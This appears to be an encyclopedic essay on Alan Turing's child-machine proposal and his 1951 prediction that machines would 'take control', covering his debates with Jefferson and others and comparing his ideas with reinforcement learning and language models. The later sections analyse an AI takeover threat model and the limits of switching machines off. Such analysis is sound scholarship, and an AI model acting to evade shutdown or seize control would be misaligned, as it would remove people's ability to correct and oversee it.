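# Alan Turing's child machine and his prediction that machines would take control

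## What Turing wrote and said about thinking machines, and whom he was answering

Alan Turing (1912–1954) was an English mathematician who worked out the theory of the modern computer in 1936, broke German naval codes during the Second World War and spent his last years at the University of Manchester. Between 1947 and 1952 he argued in lectures, a report, a journal article and on the radio that machines could think. Two of his ideas from those years are still discussed. He proposed building a simple machine that could learn, which he called a child machine, and teaching it, instead of programming a computer with adult intelligence. He also predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and at some stage "take control".

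People who worry about existential risk from AI, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future, quote both Turing's child machine proposal and his prediction that machines would take control. Turing's standing is part of the reason, since he founded the field and gave the warning before it had a name. The two ideas are also connected, because nobody specifies in advance what a machine that learns for itself will be able to do.

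A universal machine is a computer that can imitate any other calculating machine when given the right program. Turing described one on paper in 1936, and Jack Copeland, the editor of *The Essential Turing* (2004), traces the stored program of every modern computer back to it. In 1950 Turing proposed the imitation game, now usually called the Turing test, in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a human by their typed answers.

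### "Electronic brains", 1946 to 1948

Newspapers were writing about thinking machines before Turing had said much about them in public. In October 1946, papers around the world reported a speech by Viscount Mountbatten about the coming "electronic brain", in which he announced a "revolution of the mind". *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence*, an article on Oxford University Press's blog, collects press coverage from the next few years. Some of it was giddy, but other papers warned that "the controlled monster" would become "the monster in control", that humans would decline into "degenerate serfs", or that they would die out as victims of their own inventions. Machines ruling people was therefore already a stock newspaper theme when Turing was writing.

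The scientists were calmer. In November 1946 Sir Charles Darwin, grandson of the biologist, told BBC listeners about the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), the computer Turing was designing at the National Physical Laboratory in London. Darwin compared it to a brain, but Allan Jones finds no anxiety in the talk in *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses* (2016). A month later the mathematician Douglas Hartree objected on air to the phrase "electronic brain", because the programmer had to decide every possible course of action in advance.

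Turing disagreed with Hartree on this. In February 1947 he lectured on the ACE to the London Mathematical Society, in what Copeland calls the earliest known public lecture to mention computer intelligence. His main point about intelligence was that a machine should be able to learn from experience, and could do so by altering its own instructions. He also asked for "fair play" for machines. He argued that we give a mathematician another chance when he blunders now and then while trying out new methods, but would probably show a machine no mercy for doing the same.

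Turing wrote the 1948 report "Intelligent Machinery" for the National Physical Laboratory while on leave. Its main proposal was that a machine could begin with no set purpose and acquire intelligence through training. The first two objections it lists show whom he expected to answer. One is an unwillingness to admit that mankind could have rivals in intellectual power, which he thought as common among intellectuals as among anyone else, since "they have more to lose". The other is a religious belief that building such machines is "a sort of Promethean irreverence". He called both "purely emotional" and doubted that argument would change them, though he thought producing the machines might have some effect.

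### The quarrel of June 1949

On 9 June 1949 Turing's colleague Geoffrey Jefferson, professor of neurosurgery at Manchester, argued against thinking machines in his Lister Oration at the Royal College of Surgeons in London, *The Mind of Mechanical Man* (1949). Talk of wireless valves (vacuum tubes) thinking made him "despair of language". He held that no machine would write a sonnet or compose a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Gonçalves (2023) shows in *Irony with a Point* that Jefferson also thought comparing minds with machines eroded religious belief and "lends itself to certain political dogmas inimical to man's happiness", a remark that in 1949 was about communism as well as brains.

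*The Times* reported the oration the next day, and its reporter then got a reply from Turing, which ran on 11 June. The same issue reported that the university's computer in Manchester had been working on a problem Marin Mersenne had tackled in 1644: which numbers of the form 2ᵖ − 1 are prime. Turing's nephew Dermot Turing (2019) writes in *The 300-year-old sum is 70 years old* that the sum itself was unimportant and that the issue was who, or what, had been doing the thinking. Turing told the reporter that he saw no reason why the machine should not enter any field of the human intellect and "eventually compete on equal terms". He did not exclude sonnets, though he thought the comparison slightly unfair because a machine's sonnet would be "better appreciated by another machine".

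Turing added that the university was interested in exploring the possibilities of machines for their own sake. His biographer Andrew Hodges notes in *The Turing Test, 1950*, a page of his online Turing scrapbook, that finding out how far a machine could think for itself was in no way the laboratory's official purpose. Neither Max Newman, the mathematician who had brought Turing to Manchester, nor F. C. Williams, who led the engineers, would have described its work that way.

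On 14 June *The Times* printed a letter from Dom Illtyd Trethowan, a Benedictine monk of Downside Abbey. Trethowan urged "responsible scientists" to dissociate themselves from Turing's programme and asked how far "the rulers of our country" shared Turing's opinions or might come to share them. He also wrote that even materialists would have to guard themselves, "like Butler's Erewhonians", against hostile machines. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), the people have destroyed their machines because they feared the machines would overtake them.

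Turing himself named *Erewhon* about two years later, when he predicted that machines would take control. He may have been replying to the monk, but no direct evidence connects his citation to the letter. Gonçalves finds Butler's central idea, of machines as a rival species, already present without a citation in Turing's 1948 report, so Turing could well have come to it on his own. The letter does show that a critic had already brought *Erewhon* into the public argument about Turing as a warning.

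Two weeks after the interview, the *British Medical Journal* published Jefferson's oration. The accompanying editorial got Turing's initials wrong and said of his remark about sonnets that "probably he did not mean this to be taken too seriously". People have therefore disagreed about how seriously to take Turing since his first newspaper interview on the subject.

Newman tried to calm things down in the same issue. He wrote that the first question was whether a machine could imitate anything that could be called thought, and if so how much. He thought the question of whether machines could imitate every kind of thought, including poetry, could wait, and that mathematics was the most promising place to begin. His wife, the critic Lyn Irvine, called the note an attempt to "clear things up". Newman was also backing away from what Turing had said, but Turing himself did not.

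### From the seminar room to *Mind*

The argument continued on 27 October 1949, when the philosopher Dorothy Emmet brought together Turing, Jefferson, Newman, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi and others for a seminar at Manchester. According to surviving notes, published as *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, Newman told Polanyi that logic could not settle it and that people would have to work on it by experiment. The discussion did not get much further. Jonathan Swinton, in *Manchester minds and MIT ones*, speculates that one participant's obtuseness may have provoked Turing into writing his most famous paper. Jefferson's influence is clearer, because the paper directly answers the argument in his Lister Oration that a machine without feelings cannot think.

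Turing published *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* in the philosophy journal *Mind* in October 1950. He opened with the question "Can machines think?" but found the words too ambiguous and replaced the question with the imitation game. He expected that in about fifty years an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of picking out the machine after five minutes. He returned to the two emotional objections of 1948, now calling them the theological objection and the "heads in the sand" objection, and near the end he described the child machine. His friend Robin Gandy, quoted in Copeland's introduction to the paper, said that Turing meant it less as a deep contribution to philosophy than as "propaganda" to make people take the possibility of thinking machines seriously.

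### On the radio, 1951 and 1952

The BBC nearly passed over Turing as a speaker. A producer, Archibald Clow, met him in 1950 and reported "a definite hesitation in his speech", as Diane Proudfoot recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. Clow's superior overruled Clow, and the Third Programme, the BBC's highbrow network, broadcast Turing's talk "Can Digital Computers Think?" on 15 May 1951 and repeated it on 3 July. A typical programme on the network drew perhaps 90,000 listeners, according to *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004).

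The talk was the third of five by British computer pioneers, and the first three speakers disagreed about a remark Ada Lovelace had made a century earlier, that Charles Babbage's planned calculating engine could do whatever we know how to order it to perform. Hartree took this to mean that the engine could do nothing else. Newman thought the remark needed "to be received with some reserve", since even a short program can run in ways its author cannot predict. Turing went further. He agreed that a machine can only do what we order, but said we need not know what the consequences of our orders will be.

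Turing based his main argument on the universal machine, a digital computer that can imitate any device that takes in data and prints out results. If the brain is such a device, then a computer with the right program, enough storage and enough speed will behave like a brain. Turing granted that each step could be challenged. The physicist Arthur Eddington had argued that quantum mechanics made a brain's behaviour impossible to predict even in theory, and Turing estimated that imitating a brain would need a machine at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester computer. Martin Armstrong, who reviewed the talk in *The Listener*, wanted to put up his hand every few minutes and ask what Turing meant.

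In or around the same year, Turing gave a talk called "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory" to a Manchester audience. He was answering the common claim that "you cannot make a machine to think for you". Most of the talk explains how a schoolmaster might educate a machine, and it ends with the sentence about machines taking control.

Jefferson and Turing argued on air in a BBC discussion, "Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said to Think?", with Newman as a third speaker and the Cambridge philosopher Richard Braithwaite in the chair. The BBC recorded it on 10 January 1952 and broadcast it on the 14th to about 100,000 listeners. All four speakers read from prepared scripts, which Turing had revised the most. He replaced the single questioner of his 1950 test with a jury. When Newman asked about a contest with no questions barred, Turing said a machine would not stand any chance for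 "at least 100 years".

Based on that answer, Proudfoot calls it a myth that Turing expected machines to pass his test around the year 2000. But in his May 1951 talk, Turing thought it probable that by the end of the century it would be "extremely difficult to guess" whether a man or a machine was answering. Either he had a much harder test in mind in 1952 or he had grown more cautious.

In *Broadcasts and Intelligent Machinery*, a chapter of her biography of Turing (2012 edition), his mother Sara recalled that he faced most of the objections, especially Jefferson's, with only mild support from Newman. One listener called the programme "a pure gem" and another thought it sad that learned men should waste 45 minutes this way. Of the listeners the BBC polled, 54 per cent gave it one of the top two marks. Turing told a friend that Jefferson had been "rather disappointing". The two men disagreed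 but were not enemies. When the Royal Society elected Turing in 1951, Jefferson wrote that he trusted that "all your valves are glowing with satisfaction".

### What survives, and when people could read it

No recording of Turing's voice is known to exist. The BBC recorded the 1951 talks on acetate discs before transmission, but the discs are gone, and only the scripts and transcripts remain.

Even the occasion of the "Heretical Theory" is slightly uncertain. King's College, Cambridge, which holds the typescripts, catalogues it as a lecture given to the "'51 Society" at Manchester, around 1951. Copeland's introduction to the text describes The '51 Society as a BBC Home Service discussion programme, made in the BBC's Manchester studio, in which a guest spoke and a panel, often including Newman and Polanyi, responded. Both descriptions could be right, since a talk to the society could also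 have been the week's programme. Copeland's edition prints the text with the BBC's permission, which supports this reading. Neither the catalogue nor Copeland gives a transmission date.

Sara Turing first published the lecture, with some errors, in her 1959 biography of her son. A journal printed it in 1996, and Copeland published a corrected edition in 1999, in the same volume as the first printing of the 1952 discussion. The prediction was therefore in print from 1959, but it was near the back of the biography, and probably few people working on computers read it there. The 1947 lecture and the 1948 report also stayed unpublished during Turing's lifetime. The 1950 paper was the only full statement of his views that his contemporaries could look up. In it, Turing hopes that machines will compete with people in all purely intellectual fields, but he does not predict that they will take control.

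## The child machine: how it would be built and taught

Turing proposed the child machine because he wanted a quicker way to produce an intelligent program than writing it by hand. In the last section of his 1950 paper, he guessed that a machine would need no more than about 10⁹ binary digits of storage to play the imitation game well, at least against a blind man. By his figures, that is half the content of the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He was writing about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, 10⁹ digits would take a million working days, or fifty years for sixty people each working about 333 days a year, if "nothing went into the wastepaper basket".

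The sum is for a store written entirely by people. To find a way around this, Turing considered how an adult mind comes about, and listed three contributions: its initial state at birth, its education, and other experience that isn't education. A programmer might then write only the initial state and leave education and other experience to fill in the rest. Turing compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped there was so little mechanism that something like it would be easy to program. As a first approximation, he assumed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

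Turing did not expect the first child machine to be a good one. The experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, then change the design and try again. Turing compared this to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. The process should be faster than evolution, since an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can think of a change that might cure it. Later writers saw the child machine as a forerunner of seed AI, a starting system meant to improve itself far beyond its original ability, but in Turing's scheme a person makes the improvements.

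### Pleasure and pain: the 1948 version

Turing had already worked out one way of teaching such a machine in his 1948 report. He suggested that an infant's cortex is an unorganised machine, which starts with no set purpose and behaves according to outside interference. His P-type machine was an unorganised machine that a teacher trains only with signals of pleasure and pain.

One can picture the machine as a table that lists every situation it can be in and the action to take in each, with most of the actions left blank. When the machine reaches a situation with no action listed, it picks one at random, enters it tentatively and carries it out. A pain signal cancels all the tentative entries, and a pleasure signal makes them all permanent. The teacher gives pain when the machine behaves wrongly and pleasure when it does something particularly right, in the hope that wrong behaviour will become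 rare.

The scheme is crude because each signal applies to every tentative entry. Pain erases useful choices along with the bad one that prompted it, and pleasure makes permanent any useless choice that is pending when the teacher gives the signal.

Turing tried the method with pencil and paper, working through the machine's steps himself. He organised a P-type machine, with some external memory added, into a universal machine, but admitted that his procedure was not much like teaching a child. He had let the machine run for a long time under continuous pain and watched thousands of its actions until he could work out its internal state. In 1950 he wrote that he had taught one child machine "a few things", but by a method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as really successful. He was probably referring to the same work, and he reported no better result afterwards.

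### Orders and logic: the 1950 version

The 1950 paper defined reward and punishment by their effects. A punishment should make the events shortly before it unlikely to recur, and a reward should make the events that led up to it more likely to recur. Turing added that these definitions did not assume that the machine had feelings.

Turing now thought that rewards and punishments could be only part of the teaching, because each carries so little information. If the teacher has no other way of communicating, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. He gave the example of a child who learns to recite "Casabianca", the poem that begins "The boy stood on the burning deck", by guessing at the text and receiving a blow for each wrong guess. Turing remarked that the child "would probably feel very sore indeed". Picking one letter out of 26 takes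 between four and five yes-or-no answers, and the poem has roughly a thousand letters, so a child who knew no English would need more than four thousand answers, many of them blows.

The machine therefore also needed "unemotional" channels of communication. The teacher would first use rewards and punishments to train it to obey orders in a symbolic language, then teach mostly through those orders, because one typed sentence can convey what would otherwise take hundreds of punishments.

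Turing left open how much to build in at the start. The builder could keep the child machine as simple as possible, or give it a complete system of logical inference and fill most of its store with propositions, each marked with a status such as established fact, conjecture or statement by an authority. Some propositions would be "imperatives", which the machine would act on as soon as they counted as well established. If the teacher says "Do your homework now", the machine records as a fact that the teacher said so. If it also holds that everything the teacher says is true, it can infer that the imperative is well established, and it then starts the homework.

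The most important imperatives would govern which logical step the machine tries next. Many steps are permissible at any point in an argument, and the difference between "a brilliant and a footling reasoner" is how well they choose among them, since both may reason soundly. Turing thought the teacher could supply some of these rules and the machine could discover others from experience.

This second design has much more mechanism than a blank notebook, and Turing did not choose between the two. He was also undecided about what to teach first. People could start the machine on something abstract, such as chess, or buy it the best sense organs available and teach it English by pointing at things and naming them. He thought they should try both approaches.

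### The schoolmaster and the mechanic: the 1951 version

Turing's lecture "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory" contains his most concrete account of how a machine would be taught. The machine reads and answers typed remarks. It has no hands or feet and does not need to eat, so it spends most of its time on games such as chess, Go and bridge.

The machine's memory is a chronological list of everything said to it or by it and every move it has made. It also keeps what Turing called "indexes of experiences". One index might list every word the machine has met and when it occurred, and another might do the same for patterns on a Go board. When the machine has to choose, it looks up features of the present situation in the indexes, finds what it did in similar situations and checks whether the outcome was good or bad. If the precedents conflict, it can at first follow the majority. Turing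 expected a well-educated machine to work out a subtler rule for itself.

The schoolmaster has two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain, which he uses to show the machine whether an outcome was good or bad. The machine also learns to treat whatever has regularly accompanied pleasure as desirable, and whatever has regularly accompanied pain as undesirable. If the schoolmaster's angry remarks have often come before pain, the remarks alone will eventually be enough, and he can stop using the pain key.

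The last component is a tape of random 0s and 1s that the machine uses to make choices, so experience alone does not determine how it develops. An experimenter can fake the tape to influence that development. Suppose he forces the choice he wants at ten points where the machine would otherwise have chosen between two options at random. An unassisted machine would make the same ten choices with a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so about one unassisted machine in a thousand should develop as well as the faked one. Turing warned that this figure was rough, since nobody can measure "degree of development" exactly and the faked machine might also have been lucky in its other choices.

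Turing worried that education could become a way of cheating. A teacher who knew exactly how the machine worked could choose experiences that built up a structure he had planned in advance, which would amount to programming it. Turing called this almost as bad as "having a man inside the machine". He therefore proposed that a competent schoolmaster should teach the machine and be forbidden any detailed knowledge of its inner workings. The mechanic who built it could keep it running and, if he suspected a fault, return it to an earlier state and ask for the lessons again, but he could not teach. Whatever the machine learned would then have to come from ordinary teaching. Turing meant the rule as a check on the mechanic's honesty in a demonstration, and said that nobody would follow it while still experimenting.

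### Orders with unknown consequences

Ada Lovelace remarked that a computing engine can do only what we know how to order it to perform. Her objection loses much of its force if education leaves a child machine able to do things its maker never planned. Turing's first answer to her was that machines often surprised him, usually because he had calculated their behaviour carelessly or not at all. He expected critics to say that the surprise came from a creative act of his own, and replied that this would be just as true if a person or a book had surprised him. He thought the objection rested on a fallacy that philosophers and mathematicians are prone to, that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it.

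Elsewhere in the paper he gave the example of a small program he had written for the Manchester computer. The program took a sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to use its replies to predict the reply to a number they had not tried.

In his 1951 broadcast, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing said that Lovelace had described how people used computers, but that they could use them in other ways. He compared giving a machine orders to planting a seed, which one can do without understanding how it germinates. If the program did something interesting that nobody had anticipated, he was inclined to say that the machine had originated something.

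Turing wrote in 1950 that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to some extent to predict what the pupil will do. The 1951 rule kept the schoolmaster ignorant to make a demonstration fair, but Turing thought this ignorance would often arise without any rule, especially late in the machine's education. He did not expect the pupil to remain below the teacher's level, and nothing in the method keeps it there.

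### Later learning machines

Trial-and-error learning of the kind Turing described became a field called reinforcement learning. *Towards Common-Sense Reasoning via Conditional Simulation* (Freer, Roy and Tenenbaum, 2012) compared his proposals with Q-learning, a standard method in the field that dates from 1989. In its simplest form, a Q-learning program estimates how likely each action in each situation is to lead to eventual success if it makes the best choices afterwards, and it corrects these estimates as it gains experience. This roughly matches Turing's rule that rewards make the preceding behaviour more likely.

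Turing's 1950 rule, however, gives credit only to what happened shortly before the signal, while Q-learning can pass credit back to a move made long before the reward. The 1951 machine comes closer to Q-learning, since it learns to associate an angry remark with the pain that has followed it. Freer and colleagues pointed to a limit that Turing's method and Q-learning share. Children learn more from curiosity than from rewards and punishments, and Q-learning does not predict how the world will respond to an action. They thought Turing had seen part of the problem, since his "unemotional" channels would let a machine learn from patterns unrelated to reward.

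Language models get most of their ability from patterns of that kind. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers first train a model to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing. They then train it to hold a conversation and behave acceptably, often by rewarding answers that people prefer. This process has all of Turing's ingredients, including a learner that starts with little knowledge, an unemotional channel and something like the two keys. But the first and longest stage has no teacher. The text usually arrives in random order, and nobody responds to the model's predictions. Of Turing's three contributions to the adult mind, this stage seems closer to "other experience" than to education.

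Gonçalves (2024), in *Passed the Turing Test*, credits these models with proving Turing's general idea. They start from a fairly simple structure, improve with experience, and give answers that no programmer has scripted. But he holds that Turing had in mind a machine modelled on a child's brain, which runs on little energy and develops through teaching. By that standard, he finds today's models inefficient learners that use an unsustainable amount of computing power. His point about energy depends partly on his reading of Turing's character and other writings, since the 1950 paper sets no limit on power. His point about learning has firmer support, because Turing expected teaching the machine to take about as much work as teaching a child.

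Aydin and colleagues want to bring up a model "much like a child", though they do not cite Turing. They object that developers now add values last, and so superficially that users can get around them with clever prompts. Their alternative, model raising, is to rewrite the training text so that the model learns values along with knowledge from the start. All of the text would be presented as the experience of a single "I", who reads *Moby Dick* or learns about forestry from a kind grandfather. The material would go from simple to hard. Since nobody could rewrite that much text by hand, existing models would do it.

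They offered this as an idea to consider and reported no experiment. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) has since provided one piece of evidence. It trained ten models on immediate reactions that expressed a single core belief, such as being worthless or incapable. The models then chose that belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often in kinds of response they had not been trained on. First-person text can therefore teach beliefs that carry over to other kinds of response, as model raising requires. But the beliefs in this experiment were harmful, so a mistake in the rewritten text could spread in the same way.

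*Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, October 2026) explicitly connects model raising to Turing and adds a part that resembles his built-in logic. Drechsler and Plump write selected values as separate properties that a program can check, each with a priority, and some as strict rules. The program compares possible actions starting from the highest priority. If an attacker asks where someone is, telling the truth violates protection of life (priority 100) and lying violates truthfulness (priority 50), so the program ranks lying higher without a special exception. When two actions tie, it reports that it cannot decide.

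The result can be checked in a way that a trained habit cannot. But someone or something must first judge whether an action endangers life or manipulates a person, and Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that their guarantees fail if that judgement is wrong. Turing's homework example has the same weakness, because the machine obeys correctly only if it has understood the order. Drechsler and Plump's demonstration program does the comparing but leaves the harder task of understanding to another system.

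### Are children blank notebooks?

The psychologist Alison Gopnik admires Turing's proposal and thinks current AI has not carried it out. She discussed it in *Children, Creativity, and the Real Key to Intelligence*, published by the Association for Psychological Science in about 2022. Models of that time learned from hundreds of millions of words and images, whereas a child learns from a few people, animals and objects and still handles new situations better. Gopnik argued that children do better because they build theories of how the world works and look for the evidence they need.

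She gave an example of the second in Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology* (2025). Her two-year-old son, given a spoon and a whole avocado, banged it, turned it over and tried other things, most of which got no food into his mouth. She compares young children to a search that starts with random jumps and settles down later. Turing wanted a random element in his machine for a similar reason. But Gopnik also says that babies are closely attuned to facial expressions from birth, which is hard to reconcile with Turing's comparison of a child's brain to a notebook of blank sheets.

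Other researchers are now recording what infants take in. Oppenheimer (2026), in *Baby Geniuses*, describes Chen Yu's laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin, a furnished apartment with nearly 30 cameras where babies and parents wear eye trackers. Yu's findings might one day help machines learn.

Turing has a good answer to the objection about blank sheets. He only hoped that the child's brain held little mechanism, and he planned to keep changing the initial design until it learned well. If infants start with more than he thought, the first program is harder to write, but he could still follow the plan. The amount of data is harder for him to explain, because it contradicts his assumption that a machine would need about as much teaching as a child. The approach worked in practice because nobody had to do the teaching. Millions of people had already done the work he would have given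 to sixty programmers, by writing the text the models learn from. Gopnik makes much the same point against the models. In a talk reported by the John Templeton Foundation, she compared them to the folktale of stone soup, in which the villagers supply all the ingredients.

In the same talk Gopnik called large models "terrible" at thinking of something new. That is no longer true in general. By late 2026 models had proved mathematical theorems that had been open for decades, and AI agents were designing experiments, running them on computers and changing their plans based on the results. Gopnik had said she would think differently about a system that explored the external world by itself and changed its mind as a result. Agents now do this inside computer systems, but much less in the physical world. None of this work shows that AI systems can learn from as little as a child does.

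### Does a mind need a body?

In 2026 the computer scientist Peter Denning raised a different objection, that intelligence needs a body and tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that people cannot put into words. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, who argued with Turing at the Manchester seminar in 1949.

In 1948 Turing considered giving the machine a body. He imagined replacing every part of a man with machinery, including cameras, microphones and wheels, and letting the result roam the countryside to learn for itself. He thought this might well work but would be slow and impractical, so he chose a brain with little or no body. He had a doubt about this choice, because learning languages seemed to depend "rather too much on sense organs and locomotion". In 1950 he was more confident, and cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, to show that education is possible whenever teacher and pupil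 can communicate in both directions. But Keller could see and hear until she was 19 months old, and she learned language through touch, so her example shows that a pupil can do without eyes and ears, not that it can do without a body.

Language models are better evidence because they learned to use language from text alone, which counts against both Denning's objection and Turing's 1948 doubt.

Tacit knowledge is a serious obstacle for a programmer who has to write down every rule, but much less of one for a machine that learns. Turing agreed that nobody could write rules of conduct for every situation, even for traffic lights, where red and green might one day show together. But he denied that this put human behaviour beyond a machine, because behaviour can follow laws that nobody has managed to state. A language model writes grammatical English although nobody gave it a full set of rules.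 Denning's objection is strongest for manual skills, which people rarely write about in enough detail to learn from. As Gopnik wrote in a column, it is easier to build a machine that finds the right chess move than one that can pick up the scattered pieces and put them back on their squares.

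## The prediction that machines would take control, and whether Turing meant it

Turing talked about machines overtaking people in both of his 1951 talks, and later writers often merge the two. In the BBC talk he described a danger that might never arrive. His sentence about machines taking control appears only in the "Heretical Theory", as the conclusion of a short argument.

### Two passages from 1951

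Turing raised the subject near the end of *Can Digital Computers Think?*, after the rational arguments. He thought many people opposed thinking machines simply because they disliked the idea, and he could see why. A thinking machine might turn out to be cleverer than people, he wrote, "and then where should we be?" People might still keep the upper hand, perhaps by switching such machines off "at strategic moments", but he thought the human species would feel "greatly humbled" all the same.

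Turing compared the danger from machines to the danger that pigs or rats might supersede us. That is possible in theory, but people have lived with both animals for so long, without their getting much cleverer, that nobody worries about it, and we assume it would take several million years. Turing thought the "new danger" from machines was "much closer". If it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years, which made it "remote but not astronomically remote" and "certainly something which can give us anxiety". Speakers on the subject usually offered comfort by saying that machines could never imitate some particular human ability, but Turing offered none because he believed there were no such limits.

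He hedged all of this with "might" and "if". He also treated intelligence and power as separate, since he imagined people still being able to switch off machines cleverer than themselves.

Turing was less guarded in the "Heretical Theory", in a passage that Gonçalves quotes in full. He assumed "for the sake of argument" that thinking machines were a genuine possibility and considered the consequences of building them. He expected great opposition, unless religious toleration had advanced a good deal since Galileo. Intellectuals would also object for fear of losing their jobs, but Turing thought they were probably mistaken, since they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. He thought that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to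 one another. Turing concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*.

### From thinking to control

The argument in the lecture has three premises, and Turing left the last one unstated:

1. Machines that learn and think are possible.
2. Once they exist they will soon surpass us, because they do not die and can learn from one another.
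3. Machines that are more intelligent than people will end up in control.

Turing believed that such machines were possible, although in the lecture he only assumed it. In the BBC talk he compared programming a computer to behave like a brain with writing a treatise about family life on Mars while stranded on a desert island. The castaway doesn't have enough paper, and wouldn't know what to write if he did. The paper stands for storage and the treatise for the program. Turing admitted that nobody yet knew how to write the program, but he was "inclined to believe" that someone would find a way.

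In *Can Machines Think?* (1952), a reply to Turing's 1950 paper, the Manchester philosopher Wolfe Mays objected to this kind of confidence. He pointed out that something can be logically possible but physically impossible, like an elephant with wings. He believed that engineers were already finding a limit to the useful size of computers, and that a machine "as large as the Empire State Building and powered by the Niagara Falls" belonged in science fiction. This was a reasonable doubt in 1952, when Turing had no program to show. Engineers later got around the limit by making the parts smaller.

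Turing gave little support for his claim that machines would soon surpass us. Machines do have the advantage of not dying. In 1948 he had written that a person's education may take twenty years or more and that each new person has to start again, while a machine could keep everything it had learned. But people also pass on knowledge through schools and books, and they too sharpen their wits on one another. Turing needed a reason why machines would learn faster or get further than people.

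Turing gave part of a reason in the BBC talk. He explained that imitating a more complicated brain takes a larger computer but not a more complicated one, because the extra complication goes into the program. The hardware therefore sets no limit at the human level. Someone still has to produce the program, and Turing did not suggest in either talk that machines might design better machines, an idea that I. J. Good later made central to his "intelligence explosion". He had come close in his 1947 lecture, when he said that the computer would in time take over the work of its "masters", the people who planned its programs. Fiction writers had already imagined machines designing better machines. Taylor and Dorin's *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018) describes John W. Campbell's story "The Last Evolution" (1932), in which machines fighting an alien invasion design a more intelligent machine,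 which starts further rounds of improvement.

By late 2026 machines had surpassed people at some kinds of intellectual work. They had proved theorems that mathematicians had left open for decades. They were also helping to develop their successors, a reason for fast progress that Turing did not give. But they still did much less in the physical world, and they needed far more data than a child does. Turing wrote as if intelligence were a single scale on which machines would pass us once, but so far they have passed us only on some tasks.

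The biggest gap in the argument is the step from intelligence to control, since the cleverest people do not usually run countries. For machines to take control, they would need goals that control would help them achieve, or people would have to hand control to them. Turing did not discuss what goals the machines would have. His child machine learns to seek whatever has accompanied the pleasure signal, but he never asked what such a machine would do once it was cleverer than the schoolmaster who operated that signal.

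He did not explain how machines would take control either, but referred his audience to a novel. In the BBC talk he had mentioned turning off the power "at strategic moments" as a way of keeping machines subservient, but he left this out of the lecture. It works only if people can recognise those moments, which would get harder as the machines got further ahead. That is a reason to doubt the method, but it doesn't show that machines would try to get around it.

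### What *Erewhon* adds

Butler's case against machines in *Erewhon* appears in "The Book of the Machines", a work by an Erewhonian scholar that the novel's narrator translates in part. In the opening chapter, the scholar argues that the earth was once a hot ball with nothing conscious on it, yet consciousness appeared. Machines have little consciousness now, as molluscs do, but he says this does not guarantee that they will stay that way. They have changed more in a thousand years than animals have in a far longer time. He fears "the extraordinary rapidity with which they are becoming something very different", rather than any existing machine.

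The scholar imagines machines that hear without the help of human ears and have a language as intricate as ours. He expects no comparable improvement in people. He doubts that human moral influence would keep the machines in order, because he doesn't think people could ever safely rely on "the moral sense of any machine". He proposes destroying the more advanced machines while people still can, although he admits that they are harmless in themselves.

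In the later chapters, Butler explains why people would not choose to stop improving machines. Taylor and Dorin summarise his argument as saying that machines reproduce with human help, and that people put enormous labour into improving them because they believe this serves human interests. The machines live off "man's grovelling preference for his material over his spiritual interests". The scholar also worries that human bodies will degenerate once machines have made strength and skill unnecessary. Butler had imagined a milder version in an 1863 newspaper letter, in which people become to machines "what the horse and the dog are to man". The machines treat people well because they still need humans to feed and repair them.

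In Samuel Butler's account, machines take control without having to defeat anyone. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot" into English, the robots come to despise their human masters and rise up against them. Since Turing cited Butler, "in the way that is mentioned" in *Erewhon* most likely means that people would gradually come to depend on machines and serve them, with each improvement worth having at the time.

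The scholar's distrust of a machine's moral sense leaves room for hostile machines, and the monk who brought *Erewhon* into the 1949 controversy was thinking of hostility. Turing's argument also depends on machines being intelligent, whereas Butler's does not, since people can become dependent on machines much stupider than themselves. The machines in *Erewhon* never take control, because the Erewhonians follow the scholar's advice and destroy them. Turing, who did not recommend destroying machines, must therefore have been referring to the scholar's argument rather than the plot.

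### How soon

Turing gave different dates for different events. He expected machines to imitate a person well in typed conversation by about 2000, but in 1952 he put success with no questions barred at 2052 or later. He applied his figure of a thousand years to the possibility that machines might supersede us.

Turing gave no date for machines taking control, only "at some stage". *Mocking AI Panic* (Proudfoot, 2015) quotes his remark about the next millennium, then introduces his words about taking control with "And then, he said,". But the two remarks come from different talks, and as far as the texts show, Turing never connected the thousand years with the loss of control.

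The thousand years were also an outer limit. If machines could pass for people by 2000 or 2052, and would overtake us not long after they began to think, they would probably do so well before 2951. Turing never put these predictions together in public. The article on Oxford University Press's blog treats his word "remote" and his estimate of a hundred years as reassuring, and concludes that the time to plan for either dystopia or utopia is far off. But Turing called the danger remote in order to add that it was not astronomically remote.

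### Was he joking?

Mays wrote the first hostile reply by a philosopher who knew Turing's work at Manchester. According to Gonçalves, Mays later recalled that Gilbert Ryle, the editor of *Mind*, had asked him for the reply in 1950 and then found it too polemical to print. The reply is rude. Mays compared the child machine's education to the conditioning of infants in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, and pictured someone balancing a calculating machine on his knee to punish it. He wrote of the "Frankenstein nature of the machine-mind" and of a "mechanical necromancer".

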